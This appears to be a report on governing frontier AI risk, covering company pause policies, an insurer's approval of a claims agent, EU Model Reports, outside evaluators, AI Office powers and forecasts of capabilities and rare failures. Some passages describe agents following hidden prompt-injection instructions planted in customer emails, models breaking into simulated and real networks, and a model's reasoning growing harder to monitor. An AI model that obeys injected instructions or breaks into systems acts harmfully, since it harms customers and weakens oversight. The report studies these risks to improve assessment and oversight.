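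Under its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than its own and can be matched at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers could then check whether the company had lobbied for the rules whose absence it gave as a reason to continue.

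An agreement among developers would reduce the need for such clauses. Forlini reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. The leading companies have signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes pacing to mean enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. That aim is sensible, but outsiders could check a fixed delay more easily, because a company can always claim to have taken enough time.

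Staff can push the other way. By August 2026, several senior people with safety or ethics roles had left OpenAI. According to Axios, they included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had earlier led its mission alignment work; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and thought even more researchers would have left without it.

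Axios doesn't give these people's reasons for leaving, so the departures alone are weak evidence that OpenAI overruled them. The departures still affect the procedure, because assigning responsibilities clearly does little good while important positions are empty or new people are learning the work. OpenAI's compliance framework names the head of safety systems among the few people who may propose changes to it, and the person in that post left when the company was about to revise its Preparedness Framework.

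The companies defended their records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if models' abilities outpaced its safety work, and that the pause fulfilled that promise. Anthropic said that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might otherwise call for a pause. Freedman expected the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Difficulty in verifying alignment favours a company that wants to move quickly, because it has no reason to stop for a problem its tests can't detect.

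### What a deployer has to find out for itself

Most organisations that use general-purpose models buy access to them. They have to assess for themselves whether a model is good enough for a task such as processing insurance claims, because any evidence from the provider that the model is unlikely to help terrorists doesn't establish this.

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) starts from how a model will be used, because the use determines which of its faults matter. If a model sometimes writes false summaries, someone choosing a film may not care, but someone relying on a summary of a contract could lose a lot of money. General benchmarks and lists of AI risks don't distinguish between these uses.

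The IBM researchers divide the assessment into six parts. The "use case" is the broad field, such as hiring, which may have its own laws. The "use" is the specific job, such as analysing videos of interviews. The "context" covers who works with the model and where its output goes. The other three parts are the training data, the model itself, and the prompts, meaning the instructions and other input the model receives. A deployer that has assessed a model for one job can reuse the assessment of the model for the next job and concentrate on what is new.

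The information needed for an assessment is often scattered or missing. The people who choose the training data, build the product and run it may never work together, so Piorkowski and colleagues recommend assessing each part when the people who know it best are available. A buyer usually can't see the original training data, so it can only test the model's answers for signs of bias or copied material.

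Under the Code's transparency chapter, a company that builds its own AI system on a model is entitled to documentation from a provider that has signed the chapter. It can also request further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the AI Act. In Zacherl's edition of the Code, the provider must normally answer within 14 days, though it can protect trade secrets. A company that buys a finished assistant has to get the information from the seller instead, preferably by writing this requirement into the contract.

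### Why a complete list of uses doesn't work

Many companies wrote their AI approval forms when each model did one job. The applicant listed the purpose, the data and the output, and the committee approved that list. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that governing a model was then practically the same as governing its use.

An agent doesn't fit this form because it chooses its own steps. It plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent with 12 tools can use them in 12<sup>5</sup>, or 248,832, different sequences in five steps. If the committee insists on a full list, it will keep returning the application. The applicants may then write something like "general office support", which is complete only because it is broad enough to cover any task.

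The committee can instead approve limits on which files the agent can read, which outside systems it can reach, how much money it can spend and which actions it can take without a person's consent. If software enforces these limits, they hold even when the agent acts in a way nobody predicted. For example, a payment system that rejects sums over €500 is more reliable than an instruction telling the agent not to spend more than that.

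How far a company can enforce such limits depends on whom its agents deal with. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: the company governs every agent involved, it shares an environment with other organisations under agreed rules, or its agents operate on the open internet with no common authority. The company can control less by itself in each successive situation. The study therefore recommends that a deployer identify its situation before choosing controls and deciding whether to go ahead.

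### An insurer approves an agent

Suppose an insurer in the EU wants its 200 claims handlers to use an agent built on Heron for home insurance claims. The approval committee asks for a list of every task they would use it for. The project team lists 40, but in a small trial the handlers find new ones within a week, and the committee sends the application back.

The team then goes through the six parts and proposes limits:

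| Part | What the team finds | Limit or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Insurance law gives customers rights when they make a claim | Lawyers check the process before the launch |
| Use | The agent reads claims, drafts letters and books repairers | It can't reject a claim |
| Context | Letters go to customers, and bookings cost money | A handler approves every letter and any booking above €500 |
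| Data | Old claims for further training include some unfair rejections | The team removes these first |
| Model | Heron sometimes invents policy terms | Software compares quoted terms with the actual policy |
| Prompt | A customer's email could contain hidden instructions to the agent | The agent can open only the file for the current claim |

The team asks Heron's provider how often the model invents facts in long documents, how well it resists hidden instructions, and how much warning customers get before an update. The answers arrive within 14 days. They are useful but concern other kinds of documents, so the insurer also runs its own test on 300 old claims.

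The agent makes no wrong bookings in the test. By the calculation used earlier for failed break-ins, its true error rate could be as high as 1 percent. If it makes 2,000 bookings a month without a handler's approval, up to 20 could be wrong. Each wrong booking costs at most €500, so the errors would cost at most €10,000 a month, which the insurer can afford. But the old claims contained no hidden instructions, so the team plants some in a separate test. The agent follows a few of them, but it can't open other customers' files or exceed the spending limit.

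The committee approves the agent for bookings through the insurer's own system. It postpones a plan to connect the agent to a marketplace where repairers use their own agents, because nobody has agreed who pays for miscommunication between agents. It refuses the agent access to the open web. The team must apply again before it adds a tool, raises the spending limit or switches to a new version of Heron.

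When Heron's browser upgrade goes on sale in December, the insurer leaves the browser off. Heron's provider has assessed whether the upgrade would help hackers, but it hasn't tested whether an agent that reads repairers' websites would send the wrong kind of repairer, such as a plumber for a roof repair.

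## Reporting the assessment and having it checked

Heron's provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. The report describes the assessment and explains why the provider is releasing the model. Because the provider is reporting on its own work, the report is much more credible if outsiders can check it.

### What goes into a Model Report

The provider's main task is to justify the risks it has accepted. Under the Code of Practice, as Zacherl reprints it, the provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Suppose Heron's provider assumed that its filters would still stop 75 percent of attacks after criminals had time to practise. It could write that its justification no longer holds if monitoring shows a lower rate. "If the risk rises significantly" would be a poor condition because people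 could disagree about whether that had happened.

The Model Report also has to include:

- the results of every relevant test, how testers ran and scored it, how they drew out the model's full ability, and how humans did on the same tasks where such a comparison exists;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the estimate of each risk, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the model at its full ability;
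- the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model;
- the known limits of the safeguards;
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message;
- a broad outline of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans.

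Without the comparison between protected and unprotected risk, Heron's provider could report only the $3 million a year from the earlier cybercrime example, and nobody could tell that the harm would quadruple if criminals found a reliable way around the filters.

The six-month outline gives officials some warning. Heron's provider would probably have to mention in July that it was working on the browser upgrade for December, so the AI Office could ask early how the provider planned to test the upgrade.

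Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they rarely reveal unusual behaviour. If Heron does something worrying in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it in five random runs is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5 percent.

Officials would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a rare problem. The provider must supply a larger sample if the AI Office asks for one, and must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the provider decides which runs meet that test, so an official who suspects a rare problem should ask for the larger sample.

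### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The AI Office gets the full Model Report. The provider may black out only what national security laws require it to, and must send any update within five business days of approving it. The office can ask for further records, including a detailed description of the model's architecture and the key decisions in the assessment.

The public may get much less. The provider has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and not at all if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the provider can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

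Some of this secrecy is sensible. A list of the attacks that got past Heron's filters would help criminals. The commercial exception is harder to judge from outside, because a company could use it to withhold embarrassing results as well as real trade secrets. If providers stated in each summary what kind of material they had removed and whether it affected the conclusions, readers could at least tell how much they were missing.

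### Independent evaluators and their access

The Code defines independent evaluators as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, who are free to reach their own conclusions. A provider that uses no independent evaluators in its evaluations must explain in the Model Report which of the Code's exceptions applies. Otherwise it must explain its choice of evaluators and include any available reports by them, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators control whether their findings are published.

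The access that providers must give evaluators after release includes the model's written reasoning where available. Providers must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, since a later model could then do well on the tests without being any safer. They also may not sue evaluators or block their accounts for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators protect user data, avoid endangering the public and follow the provider's disclosure procedure.

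Even with these protections, evaluators still depend on the company, which can decline to invite a critical evaluator to test its next model before release. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld pre-release access to its model Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but in each case it decided how much outsiders could see.

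Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can also judge only the evidence that the company provides, even when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust demands the review. METR could still publicly dispute a rating in the February report, which is more than readers of most companies' reports can expect.

The AI Office is working on two parts of this problem. In October 2026 it published the European Commission workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which covers a planned system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. A limit on financial ties is hard to set. An organisation can risk upsetting Heron's provider if it earns 2 percent of its income from that provider, but probably not if it earns 80 percent.

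More recently, the European Commission invited participants to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in its *Call for participants* of 27 November. Embedded evaluators come from outside the company but work inside it for a long period, with access to models, systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They could inspect models that the company uses only internally, and records of past incidents. The AI Office is asking how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. It is also considering whether to rotate individual evaluators, presumably because people who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their views.

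### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for outside auditors. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers.

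The companies set dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

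Auditors check that controls such as filters are running, while evaluators test how well those filters resist attack. The auditors will start before the minimum standards exist, so they may have little to audit against at first. Stan also notes that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. The wording on the board meeting is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

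The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work, or agree on an audit scope so narrow that it leaves out the main dangers. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

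Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. Her argument still holds, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to use defined criteria, disclose their business ties before starting, and have another party review the quality of their work.

### What the AI Office can do since August

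The AI Office doesn't have to rely on anyone's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm WSGR. If talking doesn't resolve its concerns, it can:

- request information and documents;
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk;
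- in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing an information request can be enough for a fine.

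*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission's evaluations work. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights. It can require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, which prevents the provider from learning the questions. It can appoint outside experts, but must take into account any contracts they had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert who lacks independence.

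The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. It can't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have followed every rule. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

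The office may have too few staff to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can do some of the work, but officials still have to choose what to test and defend the result against a large company's lawyers.

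### The first requests for information

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or published no summary of their training content.

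The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the full statement. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made public the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned earlier, which may have been part of the August round.

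A company can answer every document request accurately and still have missed a danger, so the office has opened other sources of information. It has a tool for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the office also takes complaints from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If Heron's provider ignored such a company's questions about the model, the company could report the provider to the office.

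### Results that nobody can compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Officials may therefore be unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous, even if they have every Model Report.

Suppose two companies each test 100 beginners with a model, and 30 in each group complete a laboratory task. The first company compares them with 100 people who have only a textbook, of whom 10 succeed, and reports that its model triples the success rate. The second compares them with 100 people who have the internet, of whom 24 succeed, and reports an increase of a quarter. The two models may be equally helpful, but the first looks far more dangerous. The second company could make its result look even smaller by reporting an increase of "6 percentage points".

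GovAI also found that most evaluations cover the generally available version of a model. Versions offered through trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers fewer restrictions, are evaluated less consistently. This gap matters for biology because a vetted customer might be a university laboratory where a malicious insider already has the equipment. GovAI is also concerned that outsiders know little about what happens inside a company when a test or a user's conversation reveals a possible danger.

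### Choices that look like methods

A common format wouldn't settle every difference, because some come from value judgements. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public report on the model's tests and safeguards. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it, and decided to count refusals as successes.

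Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking exercises, fails 30 and refuses 30. Under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, it scores 70 percent. It would score 40 percent if testers counted refusals as failures, and 57 percent if they left them out. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 50 percent, the rule for refusals alone would determine whether the model needed them.

OpenAI chose the cautious rule and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the rule is presented as a detail of the method, although choosing it meant deciding whether overrating a model is worse than missing a danger. The Code calls for providers to justify their acceptance criteria, but many such decisions come earlier, for example when testers decide that they have tried hard enough. Readers can't challenge these decisions if they don't recognise them as decisions.

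### The proposed remedies and their costs

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A standard format for reporting biological uplift (GovAI) | Different baselines and units | Some repeated tests, and a format that may age quickly |
| Tests of trusted access versions (GovAI) | Gaps in what companies test | More specialist work for each version |
| A named response for each capability threshold (GovAI) | Uncertainty about what a result leads to | Less freedom for the company to adapt |
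| A public list of the steps that involve value judgements (Martino Lena) | Hidden decisions | Paperwork, and a risk of stock answers |
| Minimum standards for auditors (Desai) | Weak or conflicted audits | Higher fees and fewer eligible firms |
| Embedded evaluators (under discussion at the AI Office) | Dependence on selected information | Salaries, and more people with access to secrets |

GovAI also wants providers to report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and to set up procedures for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release.

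The standard format is probably the best value, since companies already have most of the numbers, and it could save money. If five companies each ran a trial as large as the laboratory study described earlier, they would need 380 people in comparison groups. If they used the same tasks and similar volunteers, they could share one group of 76. They would have to test a new comparison group from time to time, because what a beginner can find on the internet keeps changing.

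Martino Lena's list would also take little effort. The AI Office would maintain it, and each provider would state what it had decided at each step and why. Providers could still decide as they liked, but the office would notice if one company always stopped testing earlier than the rest. There is a real risk that providers would give stock answers, so someone at the office would have to read the answers and ask for better ones.

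Embedded evaluators would cost more, but salaries are unlikely to be the obstacle. Hosting four at €250,000 each would cost Heron's provider €1 million a year. A leak of the model's weights could cost far more, and each additional person with access slightly raises the risk of one. Strict audit standards burden small developers most. Desai accepts that much of the market will go unchecked if only large companies can afford the checks, and therefore wants the requirements to be proportionate to the risks.

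### Questions to ask of a published report

Anyone reading a system card can make a good start with five questions. The answers below are for GPT-6 Astra and draw on Martino Lena's account of the model's system card, OpenAI's statements about the release and the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

1. *What would have changed the decision?* OpenAI acknowledges in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and undertakes not to accept any further loss. This is a real condition, but readers can hold the company to it only if they know how it measures the loss.
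2. *How did the company count unclear results?* It counted refusals as successes. A low score is therefore good evidence that Astra lacks an ability, while a high score may partly reflect refusals.
3. *How bad would it be if the safeguards failed?* The refusal rates that OpenAI published, given earlier, only compare two protected models. The Critical rating is more informative here, because it describes what Astra could do for someone who got through.
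4. *Could outsiders test the model properly and publish bad news?* The institute tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off and published the unfavourable results described earlier. Anyone who read only about OpenAI's own simulation would have too favourable a picture.
5. *Where could a reasonable person have decided differently?* OpenAI released Astra despite the weaker monitoring and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. But monitoring a model's reasoning is one of the ways to find out whether it is aligned. The less reliable the monitoring became, the less OpenAI could know about the safeguard it was relying on, and a more cautious company might have waited.

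## How well risks can be predicted

When Heron's provider sends its Model Report to the AI Office, it relies on four predictions: what its next model will be able to do, how the tested model will behave once millions of people use it, how much harm will follow, and how well the safeguards will work. Researchers have checked many predictions of ability, some of behaviour, and hardly any of harm or of how well safeguards work.

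A provider can be right about a model's capabilities and badly wrong about the harm that follows, or the reverse. In 2026, models became able to break into well-defended networks sooner than test designers expected, yet by early November officials had not seen the rise in attacks they had warned about.

### What the Code asks providers to forecast

The Code of Practice, in the text that Zacherl reprints, requires every framework to include a timeline for each risk with tiers. The provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions. After release, it must use its best efforts to collect information that bears on the estimate.

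In the earlier example, Heron solved 38 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and the tier began at 50 percent. Suppose that the provider's previous model solved 20 percent a year before. A straight line through the two scores reaches 50 percent after another eight months. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so forecasters often work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The previous model's odds were 0.25, Heron's are 0.61, and the tier corresponds to odds of 1. If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, the provider will reach the tier in six to seven months. If progress is twice as fast, it will take about three months, and if it is half as fast, about 13. With only two data points, it is more honest to report a range of three to 13 months than a single date such as early 2028.

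The safety margin must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a provider has predicted the scores of five earlier models, and the real scores differed from its predictions by −1, 2, 5, 9 and 12 points. If the provider adds 12 points to its next prediction, there is still a one in six chance that the real score will be higher, because each of the six errors is equally likely to be the largest if they all come from the same source. The provider would need 19 past predictions to reduce that chance to one in 20, and few companies have assessed that many comparable models. The calculation also assumes that progress doesn't speed up.

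### Scaling laws and particular skills

The best-known forecasting tool in AI is the scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. A simple version of the curve is

loss = *k* × compute<sup>−0.05</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. (Real curves also have a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly.) A developer can train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger.

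But an assessor needs to know what the model can do, and the loss is a poor guide to that. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. A sudden rise is the most worrying for a safety team because it cannot be predicted from small models' results.

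One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If code for attacking computers makes up a thousandth of the text, a model can get much better at writing it while the average barely changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a later study discussed below, also argues that averaging hides useful information.

Another reason is that many dangerous tasks have many steps. Suppose that a break-in has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails:

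| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model's reliability at each step of a break-in can improve steadily, while a test that counts only complete break-ins shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring each step separately. This doesn't always work. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which some abilities still appeared suddenly when scored in other ways.

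Trends can also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On one common-sense quiz, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually solve such problems, and advise developers to check that performance on a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

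*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's future scores from its scores so far and its loss on individual pieces of text. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitting a standard S-shaped curve. A provider could use a similar method to estimate what a model will be able to do at the next trigger point.

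A small average error can hide a large error on a single task. If a method were off by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on another, its average error would still be only about two points. If that other task were hacking, the provider would have no useful forecast of the model's hacking ability.

Both studies also concern standard benchmarks and the first stage of training (pre-training). According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models use more computing power per answer. Heron's provider can't use a curve of loss against pre-training compute to predict how much a month of practice on hacking exercises will improve the model.

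### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People have also made forecasts by judgement, and some of these can now be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers an earlier survey and is more favourable to the forecasters. The table combines results from both. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

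| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey median, from Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | Survey median, from Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
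| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

One of the best forecasts in the table and one of the worst were about FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that models would score 32 percent at the end of 2026. They passed that figure within about four months. He did not expect 97 percent until 2030.

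Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. At low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, because the odds roughly double in both cases. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

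Even with the right curve, a forecast depends on the starting score. For the 2025 survey, Epoch AI gives a starting score of 2 percent, or 24 percent if OpenAI's model o3 is counted. The score at the end of the year was 40.7 percent. A forecaster who assumed that the odds would grow by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025 would have predicted 60 percent for the end of 2026 using the higher starting score, and 96 percent using the lower one. The forecast of 96 percent would have been very accurate, but in early 2026 there was no obvious reason to prefer it.

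Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders overestimated it only slightly. A provider that bases its timeline on a survey of outsiders may therefore be too relaxed while thinking it is neutral. But the forecasting errors in his article are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from one period of unusually fast progress, and a single surprise could explain most of them. If progress slows, the same people may overestimate it next time. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

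The 2025 survey is more representative of a normal year. Epoch AI judged the median forecasts basically right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other tests. But the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used in its risk models. Of the tests in the survey, Cybench was the closest to a risk that the Code specifies.

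Longer records are rare, but the annual State of AI Report has one. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, which its writers grade in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The share that were right, 48 percent, is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, which is a good reason for providers to state probabilities.

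AI models can now do some of this forecasting themselves. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a tournament that summer, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. A provider can therefore get a competent outside forecast at little cost. But the tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, while a provider needs to know what will happen if it releases a model with certain safeguards. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are also harder to grade, because the provider either releases the model or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

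### The UK institute's network tests

The clearest recent surprise about a dangerous AI ability came from tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly models got through them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its designers deliberately left no way in.

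On 1 December the institute announced that both Astra models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with computing costs of about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By the same reasoning as for repeated failures, 12 straight successes mean that the model's true success rate on this network was probably at least 78 percent.

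The result has limits as a forecast of real attacks. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was right for a test of ability. The other two conditions matter more, because an alert defender might have stopped a five-hour run, and a real attacker would first have to gain the access that the model got by mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

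OpenAI's ratings rose almost as fast. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it reported that Astra was Critical. A company that checked its timelines only during the yearly review of its framework could have missed the entire interval between the two levels.

OpenAI had more warning about biology, which gave it time to prepare safeguards. According to the company, it published the steps it was taking to prepare in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. For Astra, it used the same framework but had only a few days of test results to go on, which left almost no time to prepare safeguards.

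Tests also become less useful for forecasting as models improve. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The test therefore can't measure further progress or help extend a trend. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, and built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. A new test solves both problems, but it has no earlier results, so forecasters have to start again with one data point.

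### Failures too rare to see in testing

Predicting how a model will behave runs into a different difficulty, which is the sheer number of times people use it. Suppose that Heron does something harmful in one conversation in a million, at random. The chance that 10,000 test conversations reveal this at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1 percent.

If a model fails in one of every million conversations, 100 million conversations after release would produce about 100 failures. Testers would need about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If they stop at 10,000 and see none, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 failures in the 100 million conversations after release.

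In practice, a test can be too small to reveal a rare failure. Anthropic found three break-ins to real websites in its records of 141,006 runs, or about one in every 47,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have had only a 19 percent chance of revealing even one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. The researchers estimate how probable the harmful behaviour is for each query, even if that probability is tiny, rather than just recording whether it occurs. For a particular piece of text, software can calculate the probability from the model's internal probabilities, without waiting for the model to write that text.

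Most queries will have a negligible probability, but a few will be much more dangerous. As testers add queries, they find worse ones, and the probability for the worst query tends to rise in a nearly straight line when plotted on scales where each step means a tenfold increase. The researchers extend this line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries to Heron has a one in a million chance of producing instructions for an attack. Among 1,000 queries the worst has a chance of one in 200,000, and among 10,000, one in 40,000. Each tenfold increase in queries makes the worst one five times more dangerous. Going from 10,000 to 100 million takes four more such increases, so the worst query would have a chance of

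5<sup>4</sup> / 40,000 = 1/64.

No tester has seen the instructions, but the provider now has reason to expect that some user will find a question that produces them about once in every 64 times it is asked. If that user shares the question online, others can ask it as often as they like.

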